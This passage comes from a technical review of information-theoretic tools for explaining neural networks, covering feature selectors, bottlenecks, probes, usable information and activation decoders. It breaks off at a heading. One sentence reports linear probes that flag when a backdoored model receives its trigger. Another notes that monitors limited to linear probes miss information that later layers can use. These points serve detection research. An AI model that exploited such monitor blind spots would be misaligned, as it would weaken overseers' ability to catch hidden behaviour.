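Researchers can give a model only part of the input and measure how well it predicts a classifier's output, whereas MIP-IN maps the output back to the pixels. Mutual information is symmetric, so predicting the output well from part of the input proves that the two share information, just as reconstructing that part well from the output would. A classifier's output is also much easier to predict than an image.

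### Choosing the most informative features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a network, the selector, to choose k features of each input, such as ten words of a film review. They call the method L2X. If S is the chosen set, X_S contains the values of the chosen features, and Y is the classifier's output, the goal is to

maximise I(X_S;Y), where the selector chooses S after seeing X

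Nobody can compute this directly, so they train a second network, the predictor q, and use the Barber–Agakov bound with Y as the variable to recover:

I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ln q(Y|X_S)]

The selector can't change H(Y), so training adjusts both networks only to raise the second term. The predictor receives a full-size input, with zeros in place of the features the selector left out.

Gradients can't pass through a hard choice of features, so L2X uses a soft one during training. The selector gives each feature a probability pᵢ. L2X adds a separate random number, −ln(−ln u) with u uniform between 0 and 1, to each ln pᵢ. Taking the largest sum would pick feature i with probability pᵢ. L2X instead divides the sums by 0.1 and applies a softmax, which usually puts nearly all the weight on one feature. It does this k times, then multiplies each feature by the largest weight that feature received. After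 training, it takes the k features with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues then gave the original classifier only the selected features, with the rest set to zero, and counted how often it predicted the same class as it had from the full input. They also showed the selected text to paid online workers and asked them to judge the review's sentiment.

| Classifier | Features kept | Classifier agrees with its original output | People agree with it |
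|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 10 words of up to 400 | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 1 sentence of up to 15 | about 84% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

People who read whole reviews agreed 83.3% of the time, slightly less often than those who saw ten words. On four artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, L2X was the best of six methods on two and among the best on the other two.

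### How the choice of features can reveal the answer

The selector sees the whole input, and the predictor sees which features the selector kept. The objective therefore bounds I(S, X_S; Y), which includes any information about the output contained in the choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector can signal the answer through this choice.

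In the earlier example, the output is 1 when two fair coin flips differ. Neither flip alone is informative about the output, so with k = 1 the best explanation should score 0 bits. But the selector can keep the first flip when the output is 1 and the second when it is 0. The predictor can then determine the output from which flip it received, without using the flip's value, and the bound reaches 1 bit, the highest possible value.

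Jethani and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can get a perfect score by keeping at most one feature per input. Choosing one pixel out of 784 can carry 9.6 bits, while identifying a digit takes only 3.3. Choosing ten words out of 400 can carry 64 bits, while the sentiment of a review takes only 1.

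Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor separately, on inputs with a random half of the features missing. In the example with two coins, the first flip alone appears in training equally often with either output, so this predictor gives both outputs a probability of ½. The selector's code then scores 0 bits, and only keeping both flips scores 1. They use such a predictor to score existing explanations (EVAL-X) and to train a new selector (REAL-X). REAL-X has a penalty for each feature it keeps instead of a fixed k.

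The methods were compared on all ten MNIST digits. INVASE, an earlier method, and BASE-X, a version of REAL-X, both train their selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the accuracy under EVAL-X is close to the 10% expected from guessing. This number is a little unfair to L2X, because random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take 14, so EVAL-X was almost never trained on images with only one visible pixel. The conclusion still holds, because a black-or-white pixel at a fixed position allows only two guesses and so can identify at most 20% of ten equally common digits.

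Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X's explanations had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X's had 3.57.

Chen and colleagues' own tests are less vulnerable, because the original classifier had never trained with the selector and couldn't have learned an arbitrary code. But a selector can also choose features that point to the answer for the wrong reason. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a review whose writer had a terrible day and thought the film was not great. The selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then keep "terrible". Both the classifier and a human reader would probably label the review negative from that word, even though it describes the day. Such choices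 might also explain why people did slightly better with ten words than with whole reviews.

Jethani and colleagues' remedy doesn't remove every leak. In another example from Puli and colleagues, the input is three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the output copies a with 90% probability, and otherwise it copies b with 90% probability. A selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. A predictor that knows this rule is right 90% of the time and gets 0.53 bits of information about the output. Someone who knows only the value of a can be right 70% of the time and gets 0.12 bits. The difference comes from c, which the explanation never shows.

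EVAL-X doesn't take the rule into account, so it assigns a probability of 70% to the output that matches the kept flip. That output is correct 90% of the time, so the average log-probability is −0.64 bits. Always keeping a would score −0.88 and always keeping c would score −1, so EVAL-X still ranks the explanation that hides c above both. Puli and colleagues prove that no leaking explanation can achieve the best possible EVAL-X score, but a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable.

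They propose measuring the leak as the mutual information between the output and whether the selector chose this set, given the values in the set. This quantity is 0.15 bits in the example with three flips, and it is zero only if nothing leaks. They build it into a new score, STRIPE-X, which they prove ranks every explanation without a leak above every explanation with one. They used STRIPE-X to find leaks in explanations that language models gave for the sentiment of film reviews.

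Methods without a trained selector can leak too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) tested methods that score features for a given class and gave them the true class. A separate model then predicted the label better from the highest-scoring features than from the full input. Estimation error was too small to explain the difference, so the paper attributes most of it to the label influencing which features were selected.

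### Noise that limits what a layer passes on

Schulz and colleagues limit the information inside a trained image classifier instead of deleting parts of its input. They choose one layer and replace its activations R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the activation. Every activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if it is 0, the later layers receive only noise. Schulz and colleagues then look for the values of λ that minimise the classification loss plus β times the information that Z carries about R.

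That information depends on the distribution of Z over all images, which is unknown. They replace it with a distribution q in which all activations are Gaussian and independent:

I(R;Z) = E[D(p(z|r)‖q(z))] − D(p(z)‖q(z)) ≤ E[D(p(z|r)‖q(z))]

The subtracted term is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) had introduced a variational version of the bottleneck objective for training new networks, whereas here the original network stays fixed.

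The bound is easy to compute. For an activation that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the contribution is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] nats

This is zero when λ is 0, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1 and the noise disappears. With λ = ½, an activation contributes 0.64 bits if it is one standard deviation from its mean and 2.1 bits if it is three standard deviations away. Schulz and colleagues add up the contributions of all channels at each location to get a heat map in bits, then enlarge it to the size of the image. In their photograph of monkeys, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none.

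An upper bound can show that the classifier didn't need the tree. If the bound is zero in some region, the later layers received no information from the activations there, so a classifier that still recognises the monkeys can do so without that region. A lower bound of zero wouldn't show this, because a predictor may have failed to find information that the region contains. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the classifier needed a region.

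A network may also use information that it doesn't need. If a photograph shows two dogs, either may be enough to identify the class, so the optimisation can replace one of them with noise even though the unmodified network responds to both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this. The claim is also about locations in a hidden layer, where each activation depends on a whole patch of the image, so pixels under a location with a score of zero may still affect the output through neighbouring locations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore puts the bottleneck on the input itself, which also gives sharper maps.

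The values of λ can reveal the correct class, just as a choice of pixels can. Schulz and colleagues fit them to each image separately, in ten optimisation steps that use the correct class. ResNet50's accuracy then rises from 76.0% to 98.4%, although the later layers receive less information about the image. Schulz and colleagues explain that the noise removes evidence for other classes. That is probably right, but the optimisation can target that evidence only because it uses the correct class.

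They also trained a second network that predicts λ from the classifier's activations without seeing the class. With the same β, accuracy fell to 66.0%. The classifier's success on noisy images may therefore be partly due to using the label to place the noise.

### The Gaussian assumption and the evaluation

The size of the bound depends on q. Suppose two activations are copies of one standard normal variable, and both have λ = ½. Together, their noisy versions carry 0.79 bits about that variable, but the bound is 1.28 bits. The bound counts the shared signal twice because q models the activations as independent. It is also looser because q gives each noisy activation a variance of 1, while mixing equal parts of signal and noise produces a variance of ½.

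Errors of this kind can't make the bound too low, so they don't affect the claim about regions that score zero, but they do affect the other numbers. Schulz and colleagues suggest that measuring in bits allows comparisons between models, but if one model's activations are more strongly correlated than another's, its bound will be further above the true value.

They replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, once from the highest-scoring tile down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the classifier's confidence. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, their method scored 0.585 on VGG16 and 0.571 on ResNet50, while the best older method, Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.576 and 0.577. They tuned their own method to maximise this area but used published settings for the others, so differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better.

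The results with bounding boxes are more convincing. On VGG16, 59.3% of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the box, compared with 44.1% for the best older method, and the lead was equally large on ResNet50. The new method beat every older one at all three values of β tested.

### Penalising the choice of features

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, combine the two bounds. Their method, VIBI, has a selector and a predictor like those of L2X, but its objective also contains an upper bound on information about the input:

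E[ln q(Y|T)] − β E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

Here z is the choice of features, T contains their values, and r is a fixed distribution over choices. Setting β = 0 gives L2X.

The KL term limits how much information the choice z can carry about the input, so it should also limit leaks. In the example with two coins, signalling the answer through the choice adds 1 bit to the objective, and the penalty subtracts β bits if r gives both choices equal probability. The penalty therefore cancels the gain only if β is at least 1. Bang and colleagues used 0.1 in their main comparisons, so a selector could still increase its objective by using such a code.

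Tests by Bang and colleagues show that information also leaks through the features that the selector rejects. During training, the soft choice leaves small non-zero weights on these features, and the predictor can use them. On MNIST with four patches, L2X's predictor matched the classifier 95.3% of the time with the soft weights, but only 65.0% when they set the rejected features to zero. VIBI's agreement fell from 94.8% to 77.5%. On film reviews, L2X and VIBI were closer, and L2X did better in one of the four settings.

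Bang and colleagues also showed people five words from each review and asked whether it was positive, negative or neutral. The answers matched the classifier's 44.7% of the time for VIBI and 35.6% for L2X, compared with about 33% for guessing. Both rates are far below the 84.4% that Chen and colleagues report, but they showed ten words and explained a different classifier.

### Transformers and language models

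*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies both bounds to GPT-2 to look for a circuit, a small set of the model's components that is enough to perform a task. In one task, GPT-2 should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it has to complete the end year of a war that began in 1741.

The method mixes Gaussian noise into the output of each attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, using the same formula as Schulz and colleagues. It then adjusts all the λ values together so that the heads pass on as little information as possible while the model's output stays close to the original. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A second version does the same for the connections between components.

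Common alternatives replace a component's activations with those from an altered prompt, which researchers must design for each task. IBCircuit doesn't need such prompts, and Bian and colleagues report that its circuits are smaller and reproduce the model's behaviour better than those of recent methods. Each head has one λ for the whole task, so these weights can't encode the answer to an individual prompt, as a selector that makes a new choice for every input could.

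The lower bound in *IBCircuit* can guide training but can't measure information. For a circuit C, with y as the model's original output distribution for a prompt and y_C as the circuit's, it is

I(Y;C) ≥ −E[D(y‖y_C) + H(y)]

Neither term in the brackets can be negative, so the bound is never above zero. It omits the entropy of the output over the whole task, which is constant, so the omission doesn't change which circuit is best. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, includes the corresponding term in its derivation.

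Other researchers build the limit into a network from the start. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) gives each input feature its own bottleneck and trains a series of models that use less and less information. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits what the attention heads of a vision transformer can add to the representation its layers share. The measured limits are then part of the network itself, but they don't explain a network already trained without them. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a variational bottleneck to detect when models that process images and text produce false statements.

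### Predicting the output or reconstructing the input

We can bound the information between part of an image and a classifier's output by predicting the output from that part or by reconstructing the part from the output. Predicting the output is usually better. The output of a classifier with 1,000 classes has an entropy of at most 10 bits, which we can estimate by counting how often each class occurs.

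For example, Chen and colleagues' classifier gave the same answer from four patches as from the whole image for 95.8% of the 3s and 8s. If it chooses the two digits about equally often, Fano's inequality implies that the patches and their positions carry at least 0.75 of the possible 1 bit about its decision. Proving this bound by reconstructing the patches from the decision would require a good lower bound on the patches' entropy and a decoder that models the remaining uncertainty very accurately.

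Squared error also counts every detail of the image, including those that have no effect on the output. A decoder that receives only the class "dog" can't recover the colour of the grass, and its loss rises with every wrong pixel. A classifier can ignore the grass, so predicting the output well doesn't show what an attacker could learn about the image from that output.

Predicting the output requires a model that can handle incomplete inputs, and there is no ideal way to get one. Chen and colleagues used the original classifier, which had never seen reviews with 390 of 400 words replaced by zeros. If its prediction changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may be responding strangely to so many zeros. A new predictor trained on the selected features avoids this problem, but it can learn to infer the output from which features the selector chose rather than from their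 values.

A predictor trained on random masks can't learn the code, but it has to make predictions from every possible subset of features. Jethani and colleagues checked their predictor, EVAL-X, on data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models but ranked the methods almost identically. With 784 pixels there are about 10^236 subsets, too many to train a model for each.

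Noise inside a layer causes similar problems. A layer that ends in a ReLU never produces negative numbers, but Gaussian noise contains many. If the classifier fails when we replace a region with noise, the cause may be the loss of the region or the noise itself.

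## Probes and the information that a limited decoder can use

Researchers train a probe to find out how much information a representation holds about one property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. The probe is a small model that predicts the property from the representation while the network stays fixed. Variational bounds work well here because the property usually has few possible values, so its entropy is easy to estimate.

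### A probe's loss in bits

Let T be the property, R the representation, and q(t|r) the probability that the probe gives to t. The Barber–Agakov bound, with T as the variable to recover, is

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − E[−log q(T|R)]

The last term is the probe's cross-entropy, which researchers measure on new examples.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained probes to predict a word's part-of-speech tag from the vector computed for that word by a multilingual version of the language model BERT. In their English data, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits per word. BERT's vector for a word therefore carries at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about its tag.

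Cross-entropy can give a higher bound than accuracy because it accounts for the probe's confidence. Wu (2020), in *Intelligence, physics and information*, describes a classifier that distinguishes photographs of cats from those of dogs. Its predicted labels were right 91% of the time and carried 0.57 of the possible 1 bit, while its predicted probabilities carried an estimated 0.70 bits. If a classifier is overconfident, correcting its probabilities afterwards lowers the cross-entropy and so raises the bound.

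### Why mutual information can't rank layers

Pimentel and colleagues argue that we already know the true value in one sense. BERT computes R from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality R can't hold more information about the tag than S does. If every sentence also gets a different vector, as the injectivity results for language models would lead us to expect, then R determines S, and

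I(T;R) = I(T;S)

This is true of every layer that takes context into account, whether or not the network is trained. We therefore can't use mutual information to determine which of these layers represents grammar best.

The argument also changes which probe we should choose. Researchers often preferred simple probes, fearing that a complex one would learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. They recommended probes that do well on the real tags and badly on the random ones. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is.

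A perfect probe would then measure a property of language rather than of BERT. For example, BERT's vector provides I(T;S|W) more information about the tag T than the word W alone does. This difference is the information that context adds, and it is the same for any network that gives every sentence a different vector.

However, their experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 probes on BERT's vectors and 50 on vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors can't hold less information than fastText's, but they scored lower in six languages, by up to 0.13 bits.

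In the English results, fastText gave 3.22 bits, and a code that only numbers the words gave 2.97. Both encodings identify the word and ignore its context, so the difference must come from what a probe can learn from about 200,000 training words. FastText places similar words near each other, which helps the probe with rare and unseen words. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

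### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to learn a probe as well as its final error. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start.

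In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns quickly. A second method, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to its cross-entropy.

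Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model with one layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two layers that use context. The task was to predict a tag for each of about 950,000 words, either its real part of speech or a random tag from a control task. The table shows the results for the online code.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
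|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the code for them was much longer because the probe had to memorise each word's tag separately. The variational code also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

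Code length was also more stable. Accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed, while their code lengths stayed clearly different. In another test, ELMo reached 97.8% accuracy on parts of speech with a code length of 192,000 bits. A version with random weights above layer 0 came close in accuracy, at 95.7%, but its code length was 294,000 bits.

Description length can therefore distinguish representations that hold the same information. But it depends on the probe's design, its training procedure and the number of labels. With far more labels, the extra bits needed while the probe learns would be averaged over more words, so layers that differ mainly in how quickly a probe learns from them would have more similar description lengths per word.

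### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the decoder into the definition of information. They choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, and define

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any decoder f in V can reach

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the decoder doesn't see X. The usable information, or V-information, is

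I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The decoder family V must include decoders that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Computation can create usable information. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, Y is 1 when they differ, and V contains the linear classifiers with a softmax output. The mutual information between (a, b) and Y is 1 bit, but the best classifier in V gives both outcomes a probability of ½, so the usable information is zero. If a layer outputs the product ab along with a and b, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but Y = a + b − 2ab is now linear in the layer's outputs, so a linear classifier can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit of usable information.

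Processing can increase usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. The proof of the inequality relies on a decoder that could repeat any processing step itself, and a limited decoder can't always do that. The violation is useful for studying networks because a later layer can score higher than the pixels or words it came from. Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted. Some functions are easy to compute but, cryptographers believe, practically impossible to reverse, so X can make Y easy to predict while Y is almost useless for predicting X.

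If the decoders predict a Gaussian of fixed width around a linear function of X, usable information equals R² times the total variance of Y, up to the choice of units. The linear reconstruction scores described earlier therefore measure the information that linear decoders can use.

Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information when the decoder is a classifier that can match the overall frequencies of the labels, because H_V(Y) is then the true entropy. With other decoders, it can exceed the mutual information. Suppose X reveals Y, a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and the decoders predict Gaussians of variance ½. The usable information is then 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit, the entropy of the coin.

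Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for estimates from N samples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

4𝓡_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

𝓡_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. It typically falls as 1/√N. For linear Gaussian decoders whose inputs, targets and weights all have length at most 1, the error is at most about 41/√N nats with 99% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and is about 0.04 nats for a million samples. Large neural networks can fit noise much better, so the guarantee is weaker for them.

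The guarantee covers only the chosen family of decoders, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of McAllester and Stratos. Their limit still applies when usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, but it matters little for a label with 16 possible values, which carries at most 4 bits.

### Conditioning on what the word already tells us

Researchers often subtract a baseline, such as a probe's score on context-free word vectors, from the probe's score on a representation. This can hide information that the representation adds. If a property consists of two independent bits, and the word vectors contain only one and the representation contains only the other, the difference is zero even though the representation adds a full bit.

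Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give one probe a baseline and the representation, and give another the same baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference between the two probes' cross-entropies estimates the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. In reply to Pimentel and colleagues, they say that mutual information was never the goal of probing. It is useful for a network to make a property easier to read, just as it is useful to decrypt a document.

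With linear probes on ELMo, the ordinary method gave 0.20 bits about part of speech at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop from layer 1 to layer 2 was information that the word vectors already provided. In RoBERTa, a later model with 12 contextual layers, part-of-speech information beyond what the word vectors provided also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary method suggested. Conditioning made no difference for names or sentiment.

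### What a failed probe shows

Wu gives an example in which probing detects none of the information that is present. Suppose someone encrypts a set of cat and dog photographs with a method that would take an extremely long time to break. The encrypted images look like random noise, so any feasible classifier does no better than guessing, and the estimated information is about zero. But the photographs can still be recovered in principle, so the true mutual information could be as high as 1 bit.

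A different kind of encryption does remove the information. If each photograph gets its own random key of the same length, and nobody keeps the keys, the encrypted image is independent of the original. A probe would fail in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its failure whether the information is gone.

Failed decoding therefore gives no useful upper bound on mutual information. Wu notes that without knowing the true probabilities, the only rigorous upper bound is H(Y), which is 1 bit here. A failed probe can give an upper bound on usable information, but only for its own family of decoders, and only if training found nearly the best decoder in that family. Finding a nearly optimal decoder is much easier to ensure for a linear classifier than for a deep network. Barez and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. To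 prove absence, we need to know something about how the network made the representation, such as how much noise it added.

When a linear probe fails to recover a property, the low linear usable information shows that a monitoring system limited to linear probes will miss the property too. Later layers of the network may still be able to use it, because they can compute nonlinear functions.

### Decodable and used

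A successful probe shows that a property is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

Barez and colleagues describe two ways to test for use. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a linear probe found from the activations h,

h̃ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²) w

and measures whether the network's behaviour changes. If performance drops, the network probably relied on that information, unless the removal also damaged something else. If nothing changes, the network may have another copy. Removing one direction may also leave the property readable from other directions or by a nonlinear decoder, so some versions fit and remove probes repeatedly.

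Activation patching instead takes the part of the activations that the probe reads and copies it from one input's forward pass into another's. If the second input's output shifts towards the first input's property, the copied part contains information that the network can use.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected when a model with a planted backdoor had received its trigger, scoring a triggered input above an ordinary one over 99% of the time. A warning system needs only a reliable signal, but a signal that the network doesn't depend on may disappear when the model or its inputs change.

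### Recent measurements on language models

Recent studies use both description length and usable information. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimate description length with an online code, updating the probe on batches of ten examples. Both papers cite earlier evidence that variational codes are often much too long, although Voita and Titov found that online and variational codes gave similar results on ELMo.

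*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares representations by estimating usable information, which is how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another when predictions are limited to a chosen family of decoders. A conditional version measures what a representation adds beyond a third variable.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines usable information for a single example, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability the decoder gives the correct answer with the input to the probability it gives without it. If the input lowers the probability from ½ to ⅛, the value is −2 bits, which means the input made the decoder's prediction worse.

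*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) studies the steps that a model writes before answering a question, with the aim of finding steps that only repeat earlier ones. For a step S, the earlier steps E and the final answer A, it divides I(A;E,S) into four parts: unique information that only S provides, unique information that only E provides, redundant information that both provide, and synergistic information that requires both. For example, if E and S each give the result of one fair coin flip and A is whether the two results differ, the one bit of information about A is entirely synergistic. If E and S both state the answer, all the information about A is redundant.

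The unique part is the minimum of I(A;S|E) over all joint distributions with the same pairwise distributions of (A,S) and (A,E). The other parts follow by subtraction. A step counts as repetitive if its redundant information is more than c times the larger of its unique and synergistic information, where c is a constant of at least 1.

A single chain of reasoning doesn't provide a distribution, so Halder and colleagues have a language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They use a small text encoder to convert the current step, the earlier steps and the answer into vectors, sort each set of vectors into ten clusters, and count how often each combination of clusters occurs.

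With only fifty samples, the estimated mutual information between a step and the answer would still average about 1.2 bits if the two were unrelated and all the clusters were equally common. The results also depend on the number of clusters. In one example with 1,000 generated variants, the synergy at the fourth step rose from 0.12 with ten clusters to 0.34 with twenty, although the unique part remained the largest.

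In that example, a man runs x miles a day for five days at 10 miles an hour, and the model has to calculate his weekly running time. The first step already states x, which determines the answer, so the true unique information of the fourth step is zero. The estimate with ten clusters was 0.71. The method instead measures how easily the answer can be read from the clusters, which is a form of usable information.

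On a benchmark where people had marked redundant steps, the method classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for the similarity between steps and 48.4% for an older information measure. On a set of school mathematics problems, Halder and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the number of repetitive steps in a solution and its length. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because a longer solution has more steps that could be repetitive. They also averaged over groups of solutions of similar length, which removes much of the variation between individual solutions.

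The measure uses only the written steps and the answer, so it can't show which steps the model relied on. A step that repeats an earlier calculation might still help the model by placing the result closer to where it writes the answer. To find out, we would have to remove or change the step and let the model continue.

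## Reconstruction from the hidden states of language models

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance. To find properties that nobody thought to test for, researchers also train decoders that generate text from a language model's hidden state. The text can be a possible input to the model or a description of the hidden state.

### Inputs that produce nearly the same activation

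*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) defines the information in an activation as what the inputs that produce it have in common. If an activation stays the same when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", but changes when "Mary" replaces "John", it encodes only the subject of the sentence.

In practice, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, and for most language models the last hidden state almost surely belongs to a single prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore accept every input x whose activation f(x) lies within a distance ε of the activation z that they are studying:

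B(z) = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

D is usually the length of the difference between the two vectors, divided by the length of z.

There are too many possible inputs to check, so the method trains a decoder, a small language model that generates candidate inputs from an activation z. Adding noise to z or sampling more randomly produces more varied candidates. The method then runs each candidate through the original model, measures how far the resulting activation is from z, and keeps the candidates that are close. A poor decoder therefore can't cause a wrong input to be kept, but it can miss inputs that belong in the set. If it misses a whole group of them, the activation appears to hold more information than it does.

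In one case study, Huang and colleagues examined a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. For the problem 550 + 737, they took the output of one attention head at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. The problem 539 + 709 gave the same output to three decimal places, so this head's output does not depend on the tens and ones digits. Swapping the hundreds digits, as in 710 + 571, gave outputs at a distance of 0.009 from the original. Keeping the 5 but replacing the 7 with a 6, as in 570 + 691, gave outputs at a distance of 0.073.

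What the activation seems to encode therefore depends on ε. If all 810,000 possible problems are equally likely, and every problem that fits the description lies within the threshold, we can also express the result in bits:

| Threshold ε | What the inputs have in common | Information about the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 | 6.3 bits |
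| Between 0.009 and 0.073 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 7 | 5.3 bits |
| About 0.15 | At least one number starts with 5 | 2.3 bits |

Huang and colleagues generally used a threshold of 0.1 for this model, at which the order of the two digits counts as lost. They argue that different thresholds give more or less detailed versions of the same conclusion, and recommend choosing a threshold that reflects the differences later layers can probably read.

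The activation at the plus sign shows why some threshold is useful. The nearest candidates all shared the first two digits of the first number, which suggested that the activation encoded them. But the activations for any two problems were at most 0.0184 apart at this position, and replacing the activation with its average barely changed the model's answers.

A model can sometimes use the difference between two activations even when the distance between them is small. Another of their models counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Strings with three and four occurrences had activations that were close together before one of its layers and far apart after it. By the data processing inequality, the layer can't have created the information that distinguishes them, so it was already present before the layer, where a distance threshold might have counted it as lost.

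Huang and colleagues therefore check their conclusions by replacing activations and measuring the effect on the output. In the addition model, they found that the carry from the ones often fails to reach the hundreds digit in sums that require it, such as 345 + 257. This explained all of the model's mistakes. The largest model they studied had 1.5 billion parameters. A person usually has to read the samples for each part of the network.

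### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe activations in English. They make two modified copies of the language model that they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Training tries to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

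L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The activations come from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and have length 1. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

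This objective does not require readable text, and some runs in early experiments produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They gave snippets of text to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked which features a language model reading each snippet would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing from changing too much.

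They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

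### Why variance explained is not a count of bits

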